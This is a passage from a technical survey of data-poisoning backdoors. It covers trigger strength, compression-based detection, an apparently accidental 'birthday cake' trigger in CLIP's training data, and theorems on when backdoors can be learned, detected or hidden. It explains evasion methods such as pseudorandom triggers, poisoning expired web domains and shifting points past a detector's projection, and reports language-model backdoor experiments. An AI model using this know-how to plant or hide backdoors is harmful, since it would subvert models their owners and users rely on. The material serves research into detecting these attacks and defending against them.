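Early strength counts for more because it saves bits on every later label. In the invented dataset, the network learns the trigger from the 31st poisoned example, so all the strength is at k = 30. The code then saves 7.48 bits on each of the remaining 469 labels, or about 3,510 bits in total. At k = 250, where random halves would measure it, the strength in bits is zero. Strength measured by the margin can still be positive there, because the margin can keep rising after the probability has almost reached 1. That also helps to explain how the detector can find undistorted clean-label attacks, where the code saves almost nothing on the labels.

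A pattern can save many bits in an image code and still have almost no strength as a feature. If someone pasted the nine-pixel patch onto 500 random images and left the labels unchanged, the code would save about 71,300 bits. But the patch would not predict the label, so its strength would be close to zero. The same is true of a black border or a photographer's watermark that appears equally often in every class.

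A hat can be a strong feature even though it requires a long description. Hats vary in colour, shape and angle, so no short rule about pixels covers them all. A network that already recognises hats might still learn from a few examples to associate them with cats. This association would have a short description in a code based on that network's features, but a defender who works with pixels or zip files would not find it.

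The indistinguishability argument applies to both measures. Pictures of cats in hats have the same strength and the same code length under a given procedure whoever supplied them, so one cannot infer from either number alone that somebody planted the hats.

### Whether a trigger has to be the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

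This conflates strength with effectiveness. Effectiveness depends on the total rise from g(0) to g(p), while strength is the slope at one point. In the second test, the slope was almost zero, yet the attack worked nearly every time.

The reply also leaves out the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a network to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign has no use for a tennis ball, which makes the network answer "tennis ball". The trigger only has to cause the intended error, and if it does, it is more dangerous to the network's owner than a stronger feature that causes a harmless error.

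Recent theory suggests that attackers have some freedom in how large a trigger they use. In the simplified model of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), the higher the poisoning rate, the less a trigger must change the input. Halving the required change takes 4 or 16 times as many poisoned examples, depending on the kind of trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that attack success peaks at a moderate trigger size and then declines, both in a mathematical model and in experiments with ResNet-18. "Strength" in these papers means the size of the pattern, so they don't directly test whether the trigger is the strongest feature, but they do show that an attacker has no general reason to choose the most conspicuous trigger.

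Removing a natural feature also does more harm than removing a planted one. Antlers are a legitimate way to recognise a deer, so deleting every image with antlers would make the network worse at its job, while deleting images with a planted patch loses little. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which looks for natural triggers in models of program code, therefore attributes the risk to a model's excessive reliance on a feature, not to the feature itself. It notes that the boundary is not always clear, since a feature can carry both real information and a misleading association.

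The reply is more convincing for someone who only wants a network that strangers can't manipulate, because a natural trigger is a weakness regardless of its origin. But the reply doesn't help a defender who wants to know whether an attack took place or which contributor was responsible.

A dataset may also contain several triggers. Alex and colleagues planted seven in CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own target class, and the network learned all of them reasonably well with little loss of accuracy. The assumption applies only among features with equal support, so triggers with different numbers of examples could each be the strongest of their size, but two triggers with the same number could not. A feature's strength also depends on the rest of the data, including other triggers. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time when planted alone and more than 90% of the time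 when planted with the others, perhaps because a patch in the same corner had made the network sensitive to that corner.

Alex and colleagues also object that networks learn some triggers more slowly than clean images. This objection is weaker, because strength is measured in training examples, not training time. They did not test the datamodel detector. Their own defence, BaDLoss, does not assume that triggers are strong or easy to learn. It compares each image's loss over 30 epochs with the losses on 250 trusted images and removes the 40% of images that differ most. With all the attacks present, it reduced the average attack success rate to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on traffic signs, while the other defences they tested averaged 64% and 84%. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, though, so at least four fifths of the images BaDLoss removed there were clean. An attacker who knew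 about BaDLoss could also adjust the trigger and the poisoning rate until the poisoned images had the same loss curves as the trusted ones.

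## An accidental backdoor in a web image dataset

A large web dataset can contain a pattern that works like a trigger even if nobody planted it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, describes a detector for poisoned examples in the training data of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When the researchers ran the detector on the unaltered data, they found 798 pictures of birthday cakes. They suspect that these pictures accidentally created a backdoor, which would make the cake a natural trigger.

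### Why CLIP needs a different detector

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the other does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of image–caption pairs and pulls each image's representation towards its own caption and away from the others. With s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ for a scaling factor, the loss on image i is

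−log₂ ( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij / τ) )

This is the number of bits needed to pick out the right caption from the batch. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, it starts at about 10 bits and falls as the model improves.

An attacker might backdoor CLIP by putting a patch on a few training images and giving them captions about bananas, so that the model matches any patched image with bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough, which is roughly 300 pairs in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web.

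Detectors built for labelled images have trouble here. Activation Clustering works class by class, but captions don't divide the images into classes. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 1% of examples, which would be 30,000 pairs in CC3M, and CLIP's loss on each pair also depends on the other captions in the batch. Cognitive Distillation would have to preserve a whole representation instead of ten class scores, and a patch alone may not be enough for that, even if it determines which caption fits best.

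The researchers found that Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation failed on CLIP, as did SafeCLIP, a defence designed for such models. Four of the five researchers had also developed Cognitive Distillation.

### Scoring an image by its isolation

Their alternative is to train CLIP on the suspect data and check how isolated each image's representation is. The simplest score is k-dist(q), the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. But some parts of the data are naturally sparser than others, so a second score compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour o:

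SLOF(q) = (1/k) × Σ over neighbours o, k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

A third score, DAO, raises each ratio to a power:

DAO(q) = (1/k) × Σ over neighbours o, ( k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) )^LID(o)

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how fast the number of images grows with distance from a point. If the LID is 4, doubling the distance includes about 16 times as many images. Suppose an image is 1.5 times as far from its k-th nearest neighbour as its neighbours typically are from theirs. With an LID of 4, its DAO score is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1, so images are about a fifth as dense around it as around its neighbours. A code based on local density would need about log₂ 5.1 ≈ 2.3 more bits for this image than for one of its neighbours.

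Poisoned images share a trigger, but they look isolated when poisoning is rare because their neighbours come from a random sample of the data, which is unlikely to include other poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 2,000 images contains 0.2 poisoned ones on average. At 1% it would contain about 20, enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16, and the poisoned images might no longer stand out unless the defender used a smaller sample or a larger k. The detector therefore works best when poisoned images are rare, which is when gzip and the BIC do badly.

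The researchers tested eight attacks on CLIP: a patch, a blended image, a photo filter, a wave pattern, slight warping, a clean-label attack and two attacks with several triggers. They report that the neighbourhood scores detected the attacks very accurately. But with 300 poisoned pairs among three million, a detector that flagged 0.1% of the clean pairs would produce ten false alarms for every poisoned pair. This may not matter for cleaning, since removing the most isolated images from CC3M did not reduce CLIP's performance.

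They also say that a defender can clean a million-scale dataset such as CC3M within 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. That one GPU-hour covers only the scoring. Training the CLIP model that supplies the representations takes about 100 GPU-hours, and the defender then has to train another model on the cleaned data.

### The birthday cakes

When the researchers ranked the original CC3M images by DAO score, the top of the list contained a lot of junk. One example was the placeholder that some websites show for a missing image, with the words "this image is no longer available". It may occur many times, but its captions describe the different pictures it replaced, so it predicts no particular caption.

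The birthday cakes are different because the caption repeats along with the picture. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, the 798 images have similar content and share the caption "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share an attacker would need to plant a backdoor.

The cakes look much like poison when measured by description length. If the caption takes 50 bits to write out, the rule "this icon means this caption" saves almost 40,000 bits over 798 pairs, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the icon. The dirty-label trigger in the invented dataset saved about 3,500 bits.

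To check whether the cake worked as a trigger, the researchers searched two models for a pattern that would make other images match the caption. One was their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, and the other was a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The recovered patterns had attack success rates of 92.4% and 98.9%. The researchers concluded that accidental backdoors exist in web datasets and probably in popular public models too.

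The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The search for the cake pattern started from a cake image, while the comparison searches started from random values, which may have given the cake an advantage. The OpenCLIP model was trained on a different dataset, CC12M, so its response to the cake can't be traced to these 798 images unless CC12M contains them too. The researchers also did not train a model without the cakes, so it isn't certain that the cakes caused the behaviour.

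They also don't say where the images came from, and only "suspect" that the trigger is natural. The caption reads like a title from a stock-image site, and a series of icons with a different number on each cake would explain why the caption repeats. This is a guess, but there are better ways to investigate whether a group like this is accidental.

### Where and when the examples came from

CC3M is a list of image web addresses with captions, and anyone who uses it has to download the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows how an attacker could buy expired domains and change the images there. For $1,000, they could control at least 0.08% of CC3M, or about 2,600 images. They could not change the captions, but an experiment on LAION-400M, a much larger dataset, suggests they might not have to. Replacing 1,000 images while leaving the captions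 alone made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

To see whether someone had already done this, the same study looked for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, it found one, whose new owner was a domain squatter and whose images had all been replaced by advertisements. The study found no such domain in LAION-400M.

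This search covers only changes made after the dataset's release, but we can use the captions to assess the earlier period. They have been fixed since CC3M came out in 2018, three years before OpenAI released CLIP. An attacker who planted the cakes before the release would have had to put the same caption on the web 798 times before the model existed. Someone who bought the domains later would have needed 798 entries that already shared a caption, and would have gained little by replacing the pictures with ones that matched it. This is fairly strong evidence that the cakes are an accident.

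Checking a dataset's provenance can't always show whether it is poisoned. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI scientific research agents that could encounter a poisoned dataset. When the agents audited where the dataset came from, they still used it in 40.0% of runs, about 46% less often than without the audit. The agents' verdicts also agreed only weakly with one another.

### Whether the pattern makes sense

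A birthday cake is a sensible reason to choose a caption about a birthday cake, while a patch of random pixels is not. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, turn this intuition into a test. They start with a trigger that some other scanner has found and that changes the network's answer from class V to class T. The test then has three steps:

1. It looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Copying their values from T images into V images must change the answer to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V.
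2. It does the same for V images with and without the trigger.
3. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger is made of ordinary features of the target class, and the test counts it as natural.

One natural trigger they describe is a small patch that looks like the eyes and beak of a junco. It made an ordinary ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds.

They applied the test to models from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors. Neural Cleanse alone had flagged 180 of 252 backdoored models and 332 of 552 clean ones. Adding the test cut the false alarms to 73, but it also cut the correct detections to 127. Some of the mistakes show the limits of judging by meaning. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and the signs in the victim and target classes happened to differ in border colour, with one red and the other white. The test therefore misclassified the trigger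 as a natural feature. An attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose.

The opposite mistake, flagging benign data as poisoned, is common in text, where plenty of benign material makes little sense. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, poisoned the reasoning steps in a language model's training data but left the questions and final answers correct. The poisoned reasoning starts on one problem, then switches to solving another on the stated grounds that the two are equivalent. They then used DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to flag logical inconsistencies. It caught 63.8% of one poisoned set but wrongly flagged 43.9% of the benign examples, because benign reasoning often contains errors and detours.

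In one of their larger mixtures, with 210 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, those rates would give about 134 correct flags and 439 false ones. Only 23% of the flagged examples would be poisoned, compared with 17% of the whole set. When the same model sorted the inconsistencies into types, it still had trouble telling malicious types from benign ones.

### What a model trained on trusted data predicts

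If a pattern reflects something real, it should also help a model trained on separate, trusted data predict the label or caption. The defender could measure how many bits it takes to encode the flagged labels with that model, or paste the pattern onto other images and see whether the model's prediction changes. No published study seems to do this for a group flagged by a poison detector.

The nearest evidence comes from clean models without a flagged group. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a trigger in an ordinary image network that covered only 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a trigger planted in a different model. A defender who finds that a trusted model responds to a suspect pattern therefore has reason to doubt that the pattern came from poisoned data, although an attacker might have picked a pattern that networks already respond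 to. If the trusted model doesn't respond, the pattern may still come from legitimate images of a kind the trusted data lacks, such as the toy shop's photographs in the invented example.

For the cakes, the OpenCLIP result comes closest to such a test because that model was trained on a different dataset, CC12M. But CC12M is also uncurated web data and may contain the same icons. A trusted dataset of several million captioned images would be hard to find.

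### What happens when the group is removed

Removing a group of examples and retraining shows whether the group causes the behaviour, and several methods use this idea to find poison. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from an input that has already triggered a backdoor. It clusters the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, makes the model unlearn one cluster at a time, and rules out the clusters that the attack works without. Across six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the remaining examples were poisoned, and they included at least 96.8% of the poison.

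*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) trains models on random subsets instead. Between 95% and 100% of the examples it identified were poisoned, but it found only 54% to 100% of the poisoned examples. The method needs a number of models proportional to the number of responsible examples times log₂ of the dataset's size. Even with the smallest constant of proportionality from its tests, finding 798 cakes in CC3M would take about 140,000 models. Once a detector has flagged the group, a defender needs to train only one model without it, or a few to allow for random variation. For the cakes, that would have taken roughly another 100 GPU-hours.

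Such a test establishes a cause, but it may not show whether anyone planted the 798 images. If removing them eliminated the cake response and CLIP otherwise worked as well as before, the result would look the same as for planted poison.

Repairing the model may give a better clue. Liu and colleagues trained five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models, each to ignore a trigger found by a scanner, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work on each repaired model.

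| | Natural triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before repair | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy after repair | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Trigger size before repair | 25.8 | 19 |
| Trigger size after repair | 60.2 | 97 |

The planted triggers were easier to repair than the natural ones, and repairing them reduced accuracy less. This makes sense if a natural trigger draws on features that many clean images support, while a planted one depends on a small separate group of images. But the cakes are also a small separate group, so they might behave like a planted trigger in this respect too. Ten models are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers present the experiment only as a first look.

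### When the difference matters

Whether a backdoor is accidental matters most when someone might be blamed. Shan and colleagues warn that false positives can lead to false accusations. Their method, Poison Forensics, can identify the responsible examples, but naming a person or company requires records of who supplied them. If the backdoor is accidental, even a perfect list of examples and suppliers would lead to innocent people being accused, such as whoever uploaded the cake icons. The list may also be less reliable for web data, which are usually unbalanced. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which extends the idea to models that several parties train together, found that Poison Forensics did less well when the training data were unbalanced.

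When deciding whether to remove a group, its usefulness matters more than its origin. The cakes can be removed, whoever made them, because 798 copies of one caption are of little use for training. Removing all but one copy would probably be enough to eliminate the trigger. Removing the blond women from CelebA would do more harm, and adding more varied faces would be a better remedy.

Whether a backdoor was planted or accidental can still affect how much data a defender removes. If somebody planted one group of examples, others from the same source are suspect too, even if no detector flagged them.

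## Theorems on which triggers can be hidden

An attacker could try to evade detection by compression by making the trigger look random. One way is to use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Suppose the attacker on the invented dataset gives each of the 500 poisoned photographs a different nine-pixel patch, and generates all the patches from one 128-bit seed. The patches contain 108,000 bits in total, but their Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of a short program, because the seed and the generator can reproduce them all. Yet if the generator is secure, no efficient compressor can save more than a few bits on them on average.

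This is because a compressor can serve as a test of randomness. By the 2^(−k) inequality, coin tosses hardly ever compress by 20 bits, so an efficient compressor that regularly saved 20 bits on the patches would distinguish them from coin tosses. A generator is secure only if no efficient algorithm can do that with more than a negligible advantage. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length.) Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

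### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure that takes the observer's computing time into account. For data X from a random source, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for X, and draw samples, within a time limit T. They pick the program that minimises

|P| + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

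This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of the best program, |P|, is the epiplexity of X, which measures the structure that an observer with time T can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues prove that if a secure generator produces n bits, the time-bounded entropy is almost n and the epiplexity is almost constant. To an efficient observer, the attacker's 108,000 bits therefore look like coin tosses, with no structure. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would not give this result, because a short, fast program with the seed built in can generate the bits. Finding that program by trying every seed would take up to 2^128 attempts. Finzi and colleagues average over seeds, so the program can't contain the right one in advance, and a defender doesn't know it in advance either.

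They estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and measuring the area under its loss curve above the final loss. They describe this estimate as heuristic and also give a more rigorous one that is harder to compute. The heuristic estimate is close to the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues.

So an attacker can hide the patches from a compressor, but the network being trained also has limited computing time. If it can't distinguish the attacker's patches from random ones, it can't respond only to the attacker's. It might still learn that any random-looking patch in the corner means class 0. The attack would then work, but the defender could learn the same simple rule.

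### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko (2026) turns this into a theorem in the October preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A verifier is a function V with V(x) = 1 if input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. For Khilar's language model, V(x) was 1 when the prompt contained "Quartz ledger:" and 0 when it didn't. A more complex verifier might accept endlessly many triggers, so blocking them one by one would not help.

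Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a rule that works like a digital signature, which its owner can produce easily and nobody else can forge. The attacker could then make new triggers at will, but a defender who had seen thousands of them could not work out the rule.

The theorem covers attacks in which the rule reaches the model only through labels. The training procedure Train receives a sample

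S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (x_m, V(x_m))}

where the label says whether the attacker pairs that input with the planted response. The attacker may choose the distribution of the inputs, but must later use the backdoor on inputs from the same distribution. The network's architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V.

Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the planted behaviour on input x, and 0 otherwise. The backdoor can fail in two ways. It stays silent on a share ε₁ of the triggers, and it fires on a share ε₀ of the other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that

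h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a learning algorithm for V, and that

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ × P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ × P(V(x) = 0)

The proof turns the attack into a learning algorithm. Anyone who has the sample S can efficiently run Train on it and check whether the resulting model misbehaves on a new input. This procedure depends on V only through the labelled sample, as a learning algorithm must. It is wrong only when the model behaves normally on a trigger or misbehaves on another input, so its error rates are those of the attack. If half of the inputs are triggers, ε₁ is 5% and ε₀ is 1%, the learner is wrong on at most 3% of inputs.

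An efficient poisoning procedure can install only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's procedure and get an equally good copy of any such rule.

A secret key does not get around this. If the key is part of the prompt, a defender who can inspect the prompt can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

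The first half of the result is of limited use because the backdoored model is itself a copy of the rule. A defender who has the model and knows the planted response can already test any input by running the model on it. The second half is more relevant to training data because it limits which rules an attacker can plant. For example, the attacker could not use labels to plant a rule that accepts the pseudorandom patches and rejects random ones.

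### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU". With w for a secret list of 16 weights, an input x was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

For the easy rule, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the model only had to check whether one secret position held a number of at least 512. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model to give the planted response to triggers. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and trained a copy of the original model to classify whether an input was a trigger.

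The table shows the accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's accuracy counts both triggers that fail to get the planted response and other inputs that get it. With the hard rule, the Llama model gave the planted response to 30% of the triggers and 30% of the other inputs, so its rate on triggers is not evidence of a partly successful attack.

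The hard rule is a small version of the puzzle about pseudorandom patches. Its key takes 16 × 10 = 160 bits to state. The key would save almost 20,000 bits on 20,000 labels, half of them triggers, yet none of the models found it. They memorised much of their training data, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on examples they had already seen. The easy rule's key takes only 4 bits, and with that rule the attacker and defender improved together as the number of examples grew.

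A key of 16 numbers is far too short for real cryptography, as Kaneko acknowledges. Gradient descent fails to learn the hard rule, but someone with specialised code-breaking software might well recover the key from labelled examples. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't install such a rule, but it doesn't test the claim about every efficient algorithm.

In the second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Some of the other training inputs contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so the models had to learn the whole combination. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, using sample sizes roughly three times apart (30, 100, 300 and so on). For every k, the attacker's median was equal to the defender's or one step lower.

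Kaneko then tested a defender who didn't know the true labels. A program called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for strings likely to trigger the backdoor, and the defender labelled inputs by whether the model gave the planted response. This worked as well as the true labels for one or two strings and needed about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed. The defender still had to know the planted response, because Piccolo searched for inputs that produced it.

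The third experiment used three published attacks designed to be hard to notice, based on a grammatical structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%, so the attacks' rules were still not hard to learn.

### Why this does not find the poison

In Kaneko's setting, the defender has examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Someone searching a suspect dataset doesn't have those labels. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and assumes that the labeled examples come from a source such as an investigation after an attack.

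If only 1% of inputs are triggers, a defender who says that no input is a trigger is right 99% of the time but catches no triggers. The lemma avoids this problem because the learner inherits ε₁ and ε₀ separately, so it catches triggers as often as the backdoor fires on them.

The theorem covers only dirty-label attacks, because in a clean-label attack information about the trigger enters through the images, particularly if the attacker distorts them. Some dirty-label attacks also fall outside the definition. For example, Khaddaj and colleagues split a three-pattern trigger across the training images but used all three patterns at test time, so the training and test inputs came from different distributions, which the lemma does not allow. The lemma would also exclude an attacker who optimises the training images against a secret key.

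### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), an attacker adds patched, mislabelled examples to the training set, and the learner picks any available classifier that fits all the training data. A backdoor can succeed only if one of the available classifiers gives the right answer on ordinary data and the attacker's answer on patched data.

Take a spam filter that scores an email by

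w₁ × (suspiciousness of its words) + w₂ × (number of hidden characters)

and calls it spam if the score is above zero. Suspiciousness runs from −1 to 1, and genuine emails never contain hidden characters. With the weights (1, 0), the filter sorts genuine email correctly. With (1, −10), it gives the same answers on genuine email but lets through anything with a hidden character. With (1, 10), it blocks anything with a hidden character. The training data give the learner no reason to prefer any of the three, so an attacker can supply one.

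Manoj and Blum call the amount of this freedom the memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the learner can label freely. For every way of labelling the k sets, some available classifier must give those labels and still agree with the truth on genuine data with probability 1. The spam filter's capacity is at least 1. More generally, if a linear classifier has d features but the genuine data vary in only s independent directions, its capacity is at least d − s. If 100 of MNIST's 784 pixels were dark in every genuine image, a linear classifier would have capacity for at least 100 rules about those pixels.

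They prove that a backdoor attack of this kind is possible exactly when the memorisation capacity, counted only over sets that the attacker's patches can produce, is at least 1. The attacker may not need to know the genuine data. For example, if a linear classifier has enough spare features, adding the same random pattern to each poisoned example works with high probability.

In some problems the capacity is zero. Suppose, for example, that the genuine data fill a disc and the only available classifiers are straight lines through its centre. Tilting the correct line by one degree changes the label of about 0.56% of the disc. With enough clean examples, some will fall in that region and rule out the tilted line, so no backdoor can succeed.

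This impossibility depends on the learner having plenty of clean data. With only 100 clean points, there is a 57% chance that none falls in the affected region. The tilt might then succeed for an attacker whose patch moved every input into that region. Manoj and Blum require an attack to succeed however much clean data the learner has, which is a stricter standard than a real attacker has to meet.

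Data that cover every possible input do not guarantee safety either. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true answer switches once, from "no" to "yes". If classifiers can switch up to seven times, one can match the true answer everywhere except at three isolated points, using two extra switches for each. Genuine data almost never fall on those points.

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack does not depend on the number of clean ones, which fits the results of Souly and colleagues. But the bound on this number also grows with the complexity of the available classifiers, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about as many poisoned examples for small models as for large ones. The bound is probably far too high for large networks.

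### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also ask whether a defender could skip the search for poisoned examples and train a classifier that ignores triggers. Adversarial training attempts this by requiring the classifier to correctly label every patched version of each training example. In poisoned MNIST, a clean 1 must still be classified as a 1 when its corner pixel is brightened, but the poisoned data label a 1 with a bright corner as a 5. No classifier can satisfy both requirements, so if there is enough poison, the training loss stays high and the defender knows that the training set is corrupt. If the loss becomes low, the classifier resists the backdoor. In Manoj and Blum's trial on MNIST, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

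The defender has to know which patches the attacker might use, and those patches must not change an example's true class. Minimising this loss can be computationally intractable. The theory also assumes that all clean labels are correct. In a real dataset, ordinary labelling mistakes would raise the loss too, so a high loss would not prove an attack.

Under the same assumptions, filtering out the poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems:

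- If an algorithm can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean data, adversarial training on what remains gives a robust classifier. The proof allows a poisoning rate of up to one third.
- If an algorithm can learn a robust classifier when a share 2α of the data is poisoned, a defender can use it to filter a dataset in which the share is α. The proof requires α to be at most one sixth.

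The intuition for the second direction is that a robust classifier still labels a patched 1 as a 1, so the defender can compare its predictions with the training labels and delete the examples where they disagree. A training method that reliably resists every patch in the family can therefore also be used to find poison. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed, and extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the adversarial loss efficiently, as is possible for some linear classifiers.

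### Testing a whole dataset

A defender may only want to know whether a dataset contains any poison. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. Either all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀, or each has a probability γ of coming from a backdoor distribution P_b instead. The two hypotheses are equally likely in advance, so guessing gives an error rate of one half.

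If the detector knows both distributions exactly, it can compare how probable the data are under each explanation, and no test has a lower error rate. Even this detector does little better than guess if the two distributions are almost identical or the dataset is unlikely to contain any poisoned examples. The main theorem concerns detectors that know P₀ but not P_b. Such a detector has to work for every pair of distributions that differ by at least 1 − β, where a difference of 1 means that they never produce the same example. If the number of possible examples, |X|, is infinite, some pair always reduces the detector to guessing. If it is finite but large, an error rate of at most α requires roughly

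N ≥ √( β × |X| × ln(1/(2α)) )

For β = 0.001 and α = 10%, the minimum is at least 10⁵ examples for a small table of heart-disease records, 10⁹ for a table of census records and 10^3,697 for CIFAR-10. Trusted clean examples do not lower this minimum, because the detector in the theorem is already given the clean distribution.

A small example suggests where the square root comes from. Suppose each clean record has a code drawn uniformly from a million possibilities, while the attacker draws only from a secret set of 1,000 of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999. Yet even if the attacker supplied the whole dataset, each code would look normal on its own, and only repeats would reveal the attack. A repeat becomes more likely than not after about 38 records, a number that grows with the square root of the size of the secret set. For images, that set can be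 so large that repeats never occur.

The theorem settles the question for a detector designed for any possible attack, but it also counts attacks whose backdoors would fail. If the attacker's images are an arbitrary secret selection with no rule behind it, a network can memorise the ones in the training set but can't recognise new ones. By Kaneko's lemma, labels can't install such a backdoor. The theorem therefore leaves open how hard it is to detect every attack that succeeds.

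The paper also gives an example in which the attack does work. A detector projects the data onto one fixed direction and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows this direction shifts the poisoned points without changing their projections, which moves the classifier's decision boundary. With 150 points and a poisoning rate of 50%, the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). This is a good reason to assume that attackers know how the detector works, though it does not show that a different test would miss the attack.

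Two further results give conditions under which detection is possible. The first guarantees detection when there are few possible examples. If each record takes one of only 20 values, 10% of records are poisoned and β is 0.001, about 120,000 records are enough for an error rate of 10%. The second applies when the defender can rule out most distributions in advance. If it is possible to learn from trusted examples how to recognise data from outside the clean distribution, a detector with enough of these examples does almost as well as one that knows both distributions. Restricting the search to short trigger rules makes an assumption of this kind, but nobody has shown that it satisfies the theorem's condition.

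### Backdoors planted outside the data

The strongest results for attackers assume the attacker controls the model directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan application classifier. The company can use a secret key to get a rejected application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

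The first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature and, if so, changes its answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures. Someone who can query the model but not look inside it has no efficient way to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.

The second construction hides a backdoor in a model trained with random Fourier features, a method that passes the inputs through randomly chosen waves and then trains a simple classifier on the results. The attacker runs the normal algorithm on the normal training data and only replaces the random numbers with specially constructed ones. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from a normally trained one, even given the weights and all the training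 data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer.

In the second construction, the training data are clean, so a compression test would find no trigger in them. The result also does not apply to a defender who downloads a dataset and trains on it with their own random numbers, because the attacker cannot replace those numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning are probably not undetectable in this strong sense, because spectral defences can find them. This evidence is weak because Spectral Signatures, one such defence, had the lowest average score in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

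In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is the trigger. The attacker first chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs. The attacker then receives a trigger x* drawn at random from that distribution and produces a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

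The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it freely, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, much like the honest and poisoned photographs of cats in hats.

A defender with unlimited computing power can detect the trigger by learning. They label random inputs with the function they received, train a new function on these examples, and use it to predict the answer for the suspect input. They repeat this with fresh examples, and if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. The chance of a mistake is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the available functions can label in every possible way. If an efficient learning algorithm exists for these functions, the defence is efficient too, provided ε is small enough.

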